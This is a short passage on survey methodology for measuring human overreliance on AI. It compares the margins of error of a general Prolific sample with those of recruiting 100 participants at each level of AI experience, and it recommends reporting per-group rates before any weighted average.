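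In a Prolific sample of 300 with the 2024 shares, only 48 people would have no experience of AI. If individual overreliance rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error for that group is about plus or minus seven points, too wide to detect most of the differences that matter here. A short screening survey would let researchers recruit 100 people at each level of experience instead, which would give every group a margin of about five points. The overall average of such a sample would not describe any real population, so researchers should report the three rates first and then the weighted average for a named group of users.
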